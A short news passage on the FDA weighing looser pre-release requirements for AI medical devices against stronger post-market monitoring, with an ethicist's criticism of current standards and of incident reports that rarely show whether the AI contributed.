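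The FDA asks in a paper whether it could make this trade, accepting more uncertainty before release in return for robust monitoring afterwards. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. The FDA's existing incident reports are also unlikely to reveal a flaw within a month, because many reports about AI devices contain too little information to show whether the AI contributed to the incident.
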